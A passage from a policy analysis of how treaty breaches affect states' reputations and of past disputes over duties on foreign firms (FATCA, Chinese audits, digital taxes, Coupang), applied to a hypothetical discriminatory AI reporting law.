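Canadian voters might demand sanctions over a perceived violation, while voters in the other state might follow their own leader. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports evidence from the United States and Argentina that signals of withdrawal weakened support for the Paris climate agreement, especially among the leader's supporters. Withdrawing from a treaty can be lawful, so this is only indirect evidence about breaches. Foreign criticism may not restore the lost support. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* reports an experiment in which praise from other countries increased support for joining a weapons treaty, but shaming did not.

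A breach can also change how others see a state's intentions, not just its reliability. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state that violates international law on security may come to look like a threat, which is worse than looking like a poor treaty partner. If a state demanded foreign AI developers' training plans, other governments might suspect it of trying to help its own developers catch up.

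### Whether distrust spreads to other agreements

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, treats reputation as other states' estimate of how much a state will give up to keep its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as this costs it no more than some amount X. For a state with a bad reputation, the limit is a smaller amount, Y. In this simple model they know what compliance costs, and they change their estimate only when the state surprises them:

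- If complying costs less than Y, everyone expects it, so compliance earns no credit and a breach does damage.
- If it costs between Y and X, a breach harms a good reputation and compliance improves a bad one.
- If it costs more than X, everyone expects a breach, so a breach does no damage.

On this model, the example law would be a damaging breach. In a country with no large developer, extending the duty to domestic companies would be almost no burden, so a refusal would suggest that the state won't accept even a small burden to keep a promise. Breaking a trade promise while under attack would be much less damaging, because few partners would have expected the state to comply.

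Downs and Jones argued that a state has several reputations, because it often keeps some agreements more reliably than others and its partners should take this into account. After a state breaks an agreement, its partners have reason to lower their expectations only for agreements that it values no more than the broken one and whose compliance costs rise and fall for similar reasons.

Suppose a government exempts domestic developers from a reporting duty because they lobbied for the exemption. The same lobby might oppose opening public contracts to foreign models, so treaty partners should also doubt a promise to open them. They have no new reason to doubt the state's fishing treaties. They can also keep trusting an agreement to share warnings about dangerous models if the government values those warnings far more than its trade commitments.

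Guzman replies that separate reputations can strengthen some treaties. If a state's trade reputation depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more. By the same logic, a state that wants few environmental agreements has little reason to comply with those it has. The effect of a discriminatory AI reporting law on a state's reputation then depends largely on how partners classify the law. If they see it as a trade matter, they might still trust the state to exchange incident reports.

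Two surveys in 2016 tested how far distrust over one treaty extends to others. In one, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea had either kept or broken a treaty on the treatment of prisoners of war. Those who read about a breach were less confident that South Korea would keep a new treaty on protecting historical monuments in wartime, putting the chance 23.3 percentage points lower than those who read that it had complied. Among people who had read about a breach, confidence was lowest for another treaty on prisoners, 4.7 points higher for the monuments treaty, and 10 points higher than that for a treaty on tariffs.

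This pattern fits Downs and Jones, but Americans may expect better compliance with tariff treaties regardless of how the prisoners were treated. In the other survey, 1,000 South Koreans expected Americans to distrust a tariff treaty about as much as one on monuments. A public may therefore overestimate the damage a violation would do to its country's reputation, and press its government to comply for that reason.

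### Whose reputation suffers

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, doubts that the state is the right unit for analyzing reputation, because governments make the decisions. A minister who expects to lose the next election may pass a popular AI law and leave a successor to deal with the diplomatic consequences.

Other states may also expect a new government to behave differently. In Brewster's example of the American detention camp at Guantanamo Bay, a new president could fairly easily repair the damage to the country's reputation if foreigners blamed President Bush's policies for the violations. The damage would last if they instead blamed a constitution that gives every president such freedom abroad. But reputation would then give presidents little reason to comply, because none of them could do much to change it.

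Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders have their own international reputations, which their choices at home may shape as much as their foreign policy does. A reporting law that all parties supported would probably do more lasting harm than one president's decree, because foreigners could not expect the next election to reverse it.

Brewster also complains that a theory of reputation can fit any outcome. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of WTO law, the theory could have predicted either wide distrust of all American promises or slight distrust of American promises on steel, and only data can show which happens.

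### Accusations, perceptions and rulings

The data variously measure beliefs about violations, formal accusations and legal findings. A government can believe that another has broken a treaty without accusing it, and a tribunal can reject a formal accusation. A legal finding may also come years after the governments involved have reached their own conclusions.

| Research | What counted as the breach | What researchers measured afterwards |
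|---|---|---|
| Investment statistics | A formal claim, or a lost case | Foreign investment |
| Alliance statistics | A record of broken alliances | New alliances |
| Surveys on war and human rights | An accusation, with or without a denial | Support for punishment |
| Survey on climate | A broken treaty, compared with a broken informal promise | Support for punishment |
| Survey on China and Japan | A statement that a military build-up broke a promise | Belief in future promises |
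| Surveys on South Korea | A monitoring body's report | Expected compliance |

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, argue that the political damage a government suffers depends mainly on how its conduct is perceived. A government may suffer damage for conduct that lawyers can defend and avoid it after a clear violation. The EU's computing threshold, for example, could anger American officials more than an unlawful rule in a small market.

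Morse and Pratt tested how governments can deflect an accusation. In survey experiments, members of the American public and foreign policy professionals from around the world read about alleged military aggression or human rights abuses. Support for punishment fell when the accused government denied the facts or claimed that special circumstances made the law inapplicable. Attacking the law itself had no significant effect. In the American survey, a reply from an international organisation cancelled the full effect of a denial but only part of the effect of claiming special circumstances.

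A government defending the example law could hardly deny what its text says, but it could argue that AI poses a special danger. International organisations found this kind of excuse harder to rebut, and the WTO no longer has an Appellate Body to give a final ruling. However, the experiments concerned much more shocking conduct than a discriminatory filing requirement, and most people would probably never hear of a GATS dispute.

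Leaders can also influence whether their own public sees a breach at all. In *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, Reiter and Greenhill (2024) ran two survey experiments on whether American adults believed an event triggered a duty to defend an ally. They argue that vague treaty language lets leaders shape those beliefs. The same may be true of "less favourable treatment", which is no clearer to most voters than the wording of an alliance.

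### Investment after treaty claims

*Contingent Credibility* (Allee and Peinhardt, 2011) covers all countries outside the OECD from 1984 to 2007. Investment treaties increased foreign investment, but only in countries that investors did not later take to the World Bank's arbitration centre. Foreign investment fell notably in countries that faced a claim there and fell further in those that lost a case, which suggests that an adverse ruling reduces investment beyond the effect of the claim itself.

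The study has two weaknesses. First, it does not separate investors whose home countries have a treaty with the host from those whose countries do not, although only the first group loses legal protection if the host ignores its treaties. Second, an economic crisis can cause both claims and a fall in investment. Argentina faced dozens of claims after its 2001 crisis, when investors had many other reasons to stay away.

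In *Do Investor–State Disputes (Still) Harm FDI?*, Kerner and Pelc (2022) re-examined the question using 812 disputes since 1987. They argue that investors now learn less from the average claim than they used to. Fewer claims succeed, and more of them allege unfair treatment or *indirect expropriation*, in which a regulation destroys much of an investment's value. The effects on investment were mixed. Claims that a government had directly seized property still reduced investment slightly, though less than in the past.

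A developer's claim over a reporting duty would be one of these newer regulatory claims, so on this evidence it would probably deter few other investors. But the question is not settled. *Effects of Investor-State Dispute Settlements (ISDS) on Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) Flows* (Lavdari and Lavdari, 2024) used data from more than 100 countries between 2000 and 2020 and found that disputes reduce investment immediately. It compared changes in investment in countries with and without disputes, which works only if investment in both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths.

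An average can also hide differences between companies. In *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes*, Shim, Jung and Owen (2020) point out that one company's dispute may create an opportunity for another, and they expect the balance between risk and reward to vary by industry. If a state excluded one American developer for not reporting, a rival might open an office there to take over its customers. Investment could then rise even as relations between the two governments got worse.

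### What the public wants to do about a breach

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked whether people support reciprocity. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% of respondents wanted to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less.

Tingley and Tomz then surveyed 708 Americans recruited online. Respondents read about a country that had greatly increased its use of fossil fuels after promising to reduce it. About half read that the country had made the promise in a treaty, and the rest read that it had merely said it would reduce its use.

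| Response | Informal promise | Treaty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off trade | 37% | 51% | 14 |
| Criticise publicly | 48% | 59% | 11 |
| Use more fossil fuels | 3% | 2% | Not significant |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% | −7 (before rounding) |

Few respondents wanted to answer another country's pollution with pollution of their own, but many would punish that country in another area, especially if it had broken a treaty. The 95% confidence interval for the treaty's effect on support for trade sanctions runs from 7 to 21 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. This estimate compares breaking a promise made in a treaty with breaking one made without a treaty, so it doesn't show the effect of breaking a promise rather than keeping it. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, and respondents faced no consequences for ticking a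 box to end trade.

If people feel the same way about AI, a discriminatory reporting law might make foreign voters want tariffs, but it would not make them want weaker safety rules at home. A government that hopes others will return its cooperation may also need to act first. In experiments in ten large emitting countries, *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* found that only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy abroad. A promise to share incident reports if others do the same might therefore win little support.

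### Reliability among rivals and allies

Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, ran the experiment closest to the rivalry over AI. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Half were told that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This reduced the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale showed a small, significant drop.

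Takei published the hypotheses and main measures in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. But only Americans took part, and they read about weapons, not trade. Respondents still wanted to cooperate on shared concerns with a state they distrusted on other issues. Distrust may therefore lead governments to ask for more verification without ending talks.

Takei also cites research by Gibler and by Crescenzi and colleagues, which found that states with a record of breaking alliances have more difficulty forming new ones. This evidence is valuable because it concerns government behavior rather than citizens' survey responses. However, an unreliable ally may also be poor, unstable or at war, and any of these could deter new partners.

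A formal treaty does not always make the public harsher toward an uncooperative ally. According to India's World, Kiratli surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about allies that failed to cooperate with the United States. Respondents supported corrective measures but were reluctant to punish democracies, and whether the ally had a formal treaty made no significant difference. This does not contradict Tingley and Tomz, because their respondents read about a country that had broken a specific treaty promise, and an ally can disagree with American policy without breaking its alliance treaty.

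### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

A state that expects to favour its own developers can leave computer services out of its GATS schedule, so the states that take on a national treatment duty are mostly those that expected to comply. Their breaches surprise partners more than a typical state's would, and studies of actual breaches may therefore overstate the usual damage. Brewster points out that a state can also decline to sign because it fears for its reputation.

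Disputes also tend to arise between states that already cooperate closely. The United States and the EU have brought many WTO cases against each other because they trade so much, so comparing pairs of states with and without disputes would wrongly suggest that disputes increase trade. Researchers can instead compare the same two states before and after a dispute, but relations that were already worsening could explain both the dispute and any later fall in trade.

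Retaliation further complicates the results because it can end a breach or start a trade war. Suppose ten breaches provoke retaliation. In five cases the offending state repeals its law and trade rises by 10%, and in the other five it retaliates in turn and trade falls by 10%. The average effect is zero, even though trade changed in every case. Data on breaches also omit cases in which the threat of retaliation prevented one.

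Survey experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers randomly choose who reads about a breach. But they measure opinion, usually minutes after people have read a short text. The results may not predict what a trade minister would do, since a minister also has to consider exporters, allies and the next summit.

### What applies to AI reporting

The finding most likely to apply here is that distrust is strongest on subjects similar to that of the violation. If a state exempted its own developers from reporting, its other promises about foreign AI companies would probably become less credible, while its promises on fishing or extradition would lose little credibility. Rivalry should also increase the loss of trust. If American opinion follows the pattern in Takei's survey, a Chinese law aimed at American developers would reduce trust in China more than the same law from Japan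 would reduce trust in Japan.

The results on investment are harder to apply because they cover many countries, and companies could choose among them. But a government that distrusts both the United States and China has almost nowhere else to get information about frontier models. The pressure is also uneven, because a state with no frontier developer needs American reports far more than the United States needs that state's.

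Excluding an offender from cooperation on safety can also harm everyone else. Brewster argues that shutting a state out of a climate treaty for missing its targets would be worse for the climate than the breach itself. Similarly, if governments stopped warning an offending state about a model that was good at hacking, its computers would stay vulnerable and attackers could use them against other countries.

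Treaty partners can react to a breach only if they notice it. The exemption in the example law is public, but partners may not notice if a government promises to share incident reports and then withholds the most embarrassing ones. Concern for reputation is therefore more likely to discourage openly discriminatory laws than incomplete reporting, although incomplete reporting may be the greater danger.

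Guzman accepts that other interests outweigh international law more often in national security than in trade. If governments come to see frontier models as weapons, they may expect each other to break promises about them, and an expected breach does little further damage to a state's reputation. But a state that wants reports would then have had little reason to rely on its partners' promises to supply them. A demand for a rival's training plans could also look like spying, and the rival might stop cooperating even if the demand broke no treaty.

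## What followed earlier disputes over duties on foreign firms

Past disputes show what governments did, not just what survey respondents say they would do about a broken promise. American demands for bank data and audit records led to two of the best-known disputes about information. The EU's airline scheme combined a reporting duty with a charge. Digital taxes and the Korean case against Coupang, an American-owned online retailer, raise different legal questions, but they are the most recent evidence of how the United States reacts when it believes another country is treating its technology companies unfairly.

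### Airline emissions

The political dispute over charging airlines for emissions outside Europe continued after the EU court's ruling of December 2011. Other governments said the EU was infringing their sovereignty and should have worked through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. In February 2012, officials from 23 countries, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures, such as new charges on European airlines.

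China forbade its airlines to join the European Union's emissions trading scheme without permission and held up orders for Airbus aircraft worth billions of dollars. Airbus and several European airlines then warned their own governments about the cost of the dispute. In November 2012, President Obama signed a law that let the transport secretary bar American airlines from taking part.

The reporting part of the scheme met much less resistance than the charge. In May 2012, the European Commission said that almost all airlines had reported their emissions for the previous year. The exceptions were eight Chinese airlines and two Indian ones. American airlines filed their reports even though they had challenged the scheme in court.

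In November 2012, the Commission proposed suspending the scheme for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, to give ICAO time to agree on a global one. Flights within Europe stayed covered, whatever the airline's nationality. ICAO adopted its global scheme, CORSIA, in 2016. Since 2019, airlines with substantial international emissions have reported them to their home governments, which pass the totals to ICAO.

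The EU gave up most of its charge on foreign flights, but nearly every large airline now reports its emissions. The EU's law probably sped this up, since ICAO had discussed market measures for more than a decade without adopting one. ICAO's global scheme, CORSIA, is weaker because airlines only have to offset emissions above a baseline, while the EU makes them surrender allowances for all their emissions on the flights it covers. The dispute could return, because a 2023 revision of EU law told the Commission to assess CORSIA in 2026 and, if it fell short, to propose charging for flights that leave Europe.

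### Reports on American bank customers

The United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010, a year after the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities. The act requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the IRS. A bank that refuses loses 30% of certain payments it receives from the United States. The duty applies only to foreign institutions, but it partly closed a gap, since American banks already reported their customers' interest and dividends.

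Many banks could not comply without breaking privacy or bank secrecy laws at home. They also complained about the cost, and some closed Americans' accounts to avoid the work. In response, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed with the United States in February 2012 to look for a joint solution, and a model agreement followed in July.

Under the most common type of agreement, a bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the information to the IRS. The bank's home state changes its law to require banks to report information they previously had to keep confidential. Switzerland and Japan chose another type, in which banks report directly to the IRS. More than 100 jurisdictions eventually reached agreements, but some legal disputes continued. Belgium's data protection authority ruled in 2023 that the transfers breached EU privacy law, though a court later annulled the decision.

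The agreements also gave other governments a model. In 2014, the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, under which tax authorities send each other information about foreigners' accounts every year. The first exchanges took place in 2017, seven years after one country's original demand, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

The United States never joined that system. Many of its FATCA agreements commit it to sending information in return, but less than it receives. It sends partner countries data on interest paid to their residents and some other income, but not account balances, and generally not the names of the people who own or control a company that holds an account. The agreements acknowledge the need for equal exchange, but Congress has not passed the legislation this would require. The European Parliament complained about the imbalance in 2018. FinCEN has since stopped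 collecting ownership reports from American companies, which removed one possible source of the missing names.

Foreign governments have kept sending their data anyway, but their banks would lose 30% of the payments if the governments stopped, so this doesn't show that reciprocity is unimportant to them. A country that wants AI reports could also have them sent through the developer's home government, but few countries could impose a similar penalty.

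### Audits of Chinese companies

Since 2002, American law has required a public board, the PCAOB, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are. China refused to allow these inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A 2013 agreement let the board request documents in enforcement cases but did not lead to regular inspections. In 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales.

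In December of that year, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act barred trading of a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government prevented the board from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years. Affected companies also had to disclose facts that American ones did not, such as whether any directors were Chinese Communist Party officials.

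China's securities regulator accused the United States of politicising regulation, but in April 2022 it proposed dropping a rule that required on-site inspections to be conducted mainly by Chinese officials. On 12 August, five large state-owned companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later, the two countries signed an agreement that let the board choose which audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the auditors.

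More than 30 American inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November 2022. In December, the board announced that it had gained full access for the first time. Its first reports, in May 2023, covered eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven of them, so the inspections were evidently substantive.

Among these cases, this case is the best evidence that the threat of exclusion can get inspectors into a country that had refused them for years. But China did not have to give access to everything, because state-owned companies with sensitive records could leave the exchange first. The timing suggests that this made the agreement easier to sign. The American demand was also easier to defend than the example law, because the board already inspected the auditors of American companies.

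A frontier developer could leave a market in the same way, and more easily if the market were small. The government would then lose both the developer's services and its reports.

### Digital services taxes

In 2019, France introduced a 3% tax on certain digital revenue. It applied to companies of any nationality with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. Most companies above both thresholds were American, much as most developers above the EU's computing threshold are foreign.

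The US Trade Representative investigated the tax under Section 301, called it discriminatory, and announced but then suspended tariffs on French goods. It took much the same steps against Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey in 2021. That October, more than 130 countries agreed on a plan to share out the right to tax the largest companies. Several European countries promised to withdraw their taxes once the plan took effect, and the United States dropped its tariff threats against them.

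The plan never took effect, so the taxes stayed and the dispute resumed. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. India had already abolished its version. Britain made a trade deal with the United States that year and kept its tax.

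The threats continued in 2026. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that the president threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital taxes. Such a threat is meant to stop a tax before it becomes law, and if it succeeds, the tax will not appear in lists of disputes.

Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, which helps to explain why it gave way within two days. The tax was also worth far less to Canada than that trade. A reporting duty would probably also be worth far less to a government than the exports it put at risk, since it would produce a few reports a year.

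### Coupang

The dispute over Coupang is about how Korea enforces its privacy and competition laws, not about AI reporting. But the American complaints rely on Korea's November 2025 promise not to discriminate in its digital rules, and the United States could use the same promise against Korea's AI law.

Coupang, Korea's biggest online retailer, is owned by a Delaware company based in Seattle and listed on the New York Stock Exchange. OhmyNews' *쿠팡, 로비스트 56%가 트럼프 인맥"... 미 시민단체의 지적* summarises a memo in which Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out that over 90% of the company's revenue comes from Korea and that its largest shareholder is SoftBank of Japan.

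In November 2025, Coupang disclosed that a former employee had accessed the data of more than 33 million customers. The Korean parliament questioned the company on 17 December, and the government formed a task force of several ministries and agencies. The US trade office cancelled a meeting with Korean officials on 18 December, according to The Korea Herald's *Coupang data breach reignites Korea’s push for tougher platform rules*. Korea said the two sides had postponed it for lack of time.

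#### The petition and the arbitration notice

On 22 January 2026, two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, asked the US government to act and threatened Korea with arbitration. They held Coupang shares worth about $1.5 billion, according to The Korea Herald. Their *Section 301 Petition* (2026) accused Korea of using a limited data breach as a pretext for a government-wide pressure campaign.

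Coupang's US investors based their arbitration notice on the Korea–US trade agreement. According to ZDNet Korea's *美 쿠팡 투자사, 韓 정부 대응 문제 삼아 국제중재 검토...법무부 "적극 대응* (2026), they alleged breaches of national treatment, most-favoured-nation treatment, fair treatment and the ban on expropriation, and claimed billions of dollars in losses. Korea's prime minister denied that Korea was acting against Coupang because it was American.

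The investors withdrew the petition in March. In a statement, Greenoaks and Altimeter said that the trade office's plans for broader investigations had made it redundant and that their possible treaty claim was unaffected. Korea's trade ministry responded that the office had not yet named the countries it would investigate, according to The Korea Herald's *US investors drop Section 301 petition over Coupang probe*.

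The arbitration had not begun when its compulsory 90-day waiting period ended on 22 April. The two sides had not settled but planned to keep talking, according to 서 (2026), in *정부-쿠팡 투자사 간 ISDS, 90일 사전협상기간 종료*. Chung Hong-sik, a law professor and former justice ministry official, expected the investors to wait because Korea had not yet penalised Coupang, and noted that such notices can go unused for years. The fines that followed removed that reason for waiting, but OhmyNews, writing after Public Citizen published its memo on 29 October, still reported only that the investors intended to go to arbitration. Some American outlets confused the notice with a claim and reported that proceedings had already started.

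#### The fines

On 11 June, Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won, or about $420 million at the time. *쿠팡 제재 1조원대⋯"지방 투자·고용 위축 우려* (구, 2026) divides the fine into 423.6 billion won for the breach and 201.1 billion won mainly for collecting records of members' online activity without permission. On 8 October, Coupang announced two lawsuits challenging the penalties, according to *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (The News International, 2026). In November, a court suspended the second fine but left the fine for the breach in force.

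The Fair Trade Commission, Korea's competition regulator, announced a separate provisional fine of 300.8 billion won on 9 November. It accused Coupang's food delivery service of making restaurants offer it terms at least as good as those they gave its rivals.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Closed for Competition* (2026), a staff report of 1 July, presents the fullest case that Korea is discriminating. It counts more than ten agencies, over 4,000 document requests and at least 652 interviews with employees. It also argues that the privacy fine far exceeded those on Korean companies for more serious breaches. Much of its evidence is Coupang's documents and a senior Coupang executive's testimony. Korea's presidential office replied that the report neglected the government's side, according to The Business Times' *How a dispute over e-commerce firm Coupang is testing US-South Korea ties*.

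The size of Coupang's fine is weak evidence of discrimination. In August 2025, the same regulator fined SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, 134.8 billion won for a breach that affected about 23 million people. Coupang's fine was roughly twice as large per person affected, but Coupang is a much bigger company. Its fine was about 1% of its 2024 revenue, compared with about 0.8% for SK Telecom. The number of investigations into Coupang could be better evidence if someone compared it with the number a Korean company faced after a similar breach.

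Korean officials say they apply the law regardless of nationality. The Korea Times reports in *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* that Ju Biung-ghi, who chairs the Fair Trade Commission, repeated this after a court allowed an inspection that Coupang had resisted. In an interview for *Coupang uses US lobbying to frame Korean sanctions as discrimination* (Lee, 2026), the ruling party lawmaker Min Byoung-dug pointed to Naver's 26.7 billion won fine in 2020 and to action against the delivery app Baedal Minjok.

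The delivery case supports a slightly different point from the one Min wanted to make. The commission provisionally fined the app's operator, Woowa Brothers, at the same time as Coupang. The combined total in EconoTimes' *South Korea Sets Provisional $220.59 Million Fine for Coupang* (2026) implies a fine of about 331 billion won for Woowa Brothers, more than Coupang's. That makes it hard to argue that Korea singled out an American company in this case. But the German company Delivery Hero bought Woowa Brothers in 2021, so the fine is weak evidence of how Korea treats Korean-owned companies.

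#### The effect on relations with the United States

American officials have repeatedly linked the case to trade. In July, a White House official said Korea had "singled out" Coupang, according to The Korea Times' *White House official says Coupang 'singled out' by Lee gov't* (2026). On 25 November, a White House official quoted by Fox News accused Korea of breaking its promise to treat American technology companies fairly. A State Department official added that the competition regulator's attacks threatened the development of the alliance. Segye Ilbo's *韓 쿠팡 과징금, 국가 간 약속 어긴 행위* reports that the remarks came on the same day the US trade office announced tariffs over alleged excess production. The Korean embassy replied that Korea was keeping its agreement and that the fines were lawful.

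The harm to Korea from the dispute is harder to establish. In January, a few days after the investors filed their petition, President Trump announced that tariffs on Korean cars and other goods would rise from 15% to 25%. But Trump said the reason was that Korea's parliament had not enacted the trade deal, according to FOX Business' *US-South Korea trade tensions flare over treatment of American tech firms*. In October, the United States delayed or denied visas for two Korean lawmakers, which added to concern in Korea that the dispute was spreading to diplomacy. The November accusation came with no specific measures, according to Mediafax's *Scandal de 688 de milioane de dolari* (2026).

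The largest item at risk is the $350 billion that Korea promised to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Korea has already chosen a first project, a gas-fired power plant in Texas. The Korea Times reports that the dispute is complicating talks about the next ones, though those talks also have to settle financing and profitability. In July, Korea's ambassador said both countries wanted to keep the issue from burdening their relations, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US share need to 'stably' manage Coupang issue* (2026).

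In *Coupang issue becomes bellwether for Korea's treatment of US firms* (Lee, 2026), Tami Overby, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, said that a pattern of cases was eroding trust and that investment alone could not make up for the loss. This fits the research on reputation, in which distrust is strongest on similar subjects. But Overby works for a firm that advises businesses, and American officials also have a tactical reason to complain about discrimination while bargaining over money.

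Lobbying also makes it harder to know what the US government believes. According to Min, Coupang spent $10.75 million on American lobbying in the five years after its 2021 listing, and its lobbyists increased from 4 to 32. Lobbying does not make a complaint false, but the White House might not have heard about the same fine if a company with less money had received it.

In *Korea's Regulatory Discrimination Against US Tech Firms Demands a Solution*, Nagrath (2026) proposes a dedicated procedure for settling digital trade disputes between the two countries. The promise of November 2025 includes no such procedure. An agreed procedure would also help with a dispute over AI reporting, provided that it allowed review of confidential reports and that the United States accepted losing some cases.

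### Pressure on EU rules and cooperation on AI

The United States has made similar complaints about two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act on competition and the Digital Services Act on online content. In December 2025, its trade office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course. One was Mistral AI, Europe's leading model developer. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a group of American lawmakers urged President Trump in July 2026 to open a Section 301 investigation of both laws. The European Commission rejects the claim that the laws unfairly target Americans. Despite the pressure, the EU began enforcing its reporting duties for AI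 in August, as planned.

No government is known to have withheld AI talks, an incident channel or cooperation between safety institutes because another state had passed an AI reporting law. The closest example is from December 2025, when the United States paused a technology agreement with Britain that covered AI, including work between the two countries' AI testing institutes. The reported reasons were wider trade disagreements, including over food standards and Britain's digital services tax. Britain had no reporting law for frontier developers, so such a law cannot have been the cause. But the episode shows that the United States is willing to hold back a technology agreement over a dispute about something else.

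Developers' decisions about access do not depend closely on reporting laws. The AI Act alone does not seem to explain the EU's trouble getting access to Mythos, because OpenAI shared its own cybersecurity model with the EU while subject to the same law. Anthropic also later withheld a version of Mythos from Britain, which is outside the Act.

The absence of a case is not yet very reassuring, because the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months and Korea has mostly deferred its fines. A refusal to cooperate could also go unnoticed, for instance if an institute answered its partner's questions more slowly.

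### Market power, reciprocity and shared standards

The table compares the disputes on three points that seem to have affected their outcomes.

| Dispute | Market power | Reciprocity | Shared standard | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline emissions | Large EU market, but China and the United States both opposed | The EU could exempt incoming flights from countries with equivalent measures | Global scheme agreed in 2016 | Charge suspended for long-haul flights; reports now go to home governments |
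| FATCA | Access to American payments | The United States sends less than it receives | Common Reporting Standard, which the United States has not joined | Reporting continues |
| Chinese audits | Access to American investors | Mutual on paper, mainly American inspections in practice | American inspection rules | Inspectors gained access |
| Digital taxes | American tariffs outweighed most countries' leverage | European states offered to withdraw taxes under a global plan | Agreed in 2021, never took effect | Canada and India gave way; Britain kept its tax |
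| Coupang | Korea controls the market; the United States controls tariffs | Investment and fair treatment in return for lower tariffs | None, only a general promise | Unresolved |

**Market power.** The United States obtained information from foreign banks and auditors because they, or their clients, could not easily do without American money. The EU also has a large market, but it did not prevail when China and the United States both opposed it. A medium-sized country that enacted the example law would be in a weaker position than the EU. It might get reports from a developer that valued its customers there, but it would be unlikely to win a tariff war over those reports.

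Reciprocity seems to have affected how other governments felt about supplying information more than whether they supplied it. FATCA survived for years even though the United States gave its partners less information than it received. A country without that leverage would have to offer something in return, such as its own test results or early warning of attacks on its networks that involve the developer's models. Exempting its own developers from the reporting duty would make the arrangement less reciprocal.

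A shared standard helped most when it also changed who received the reports. Banks and airlines came to report to their home governments, which removed much of the legal conflict and most of the complaints about sovereignty. The digital tax plan shows the danger of relying on a future standard, because the standard was never adopted and the dispute was only postponed. AI does not yet have an equivalent of ICAO or the OECD tax standard, both of which took years to produce results even though an existing organisation ran the negotiations.

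These five disputes are a selected sample and should not be used to estimate how often such duties succeed. They are well known because they involved large economies and escalated far enough to make the news. Many duties on foreign companies never escalate that far, so studying only the famous disputes would make diplomatic crises seem more common than they are. Since 2018, the EU has required many foreign companies that handle its residents' data to appoint a local representative, and no government has brought a WTO case over it. The American survey of foreign-owned businesses is even less well known.

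The sample also leaves out laws that governments abandoned early. Korea's parliament had planned to pass a law on online platforms in the first half of 2025, but the bill stalled after the United States objected during tariff talks. This left no statute or fine to dispute, although US pressure had changed Korean policy more than the later accusations over Coupang did. Ministries may drop some AI reporting duties in the same way, to avoid a dispute with the United States or China.
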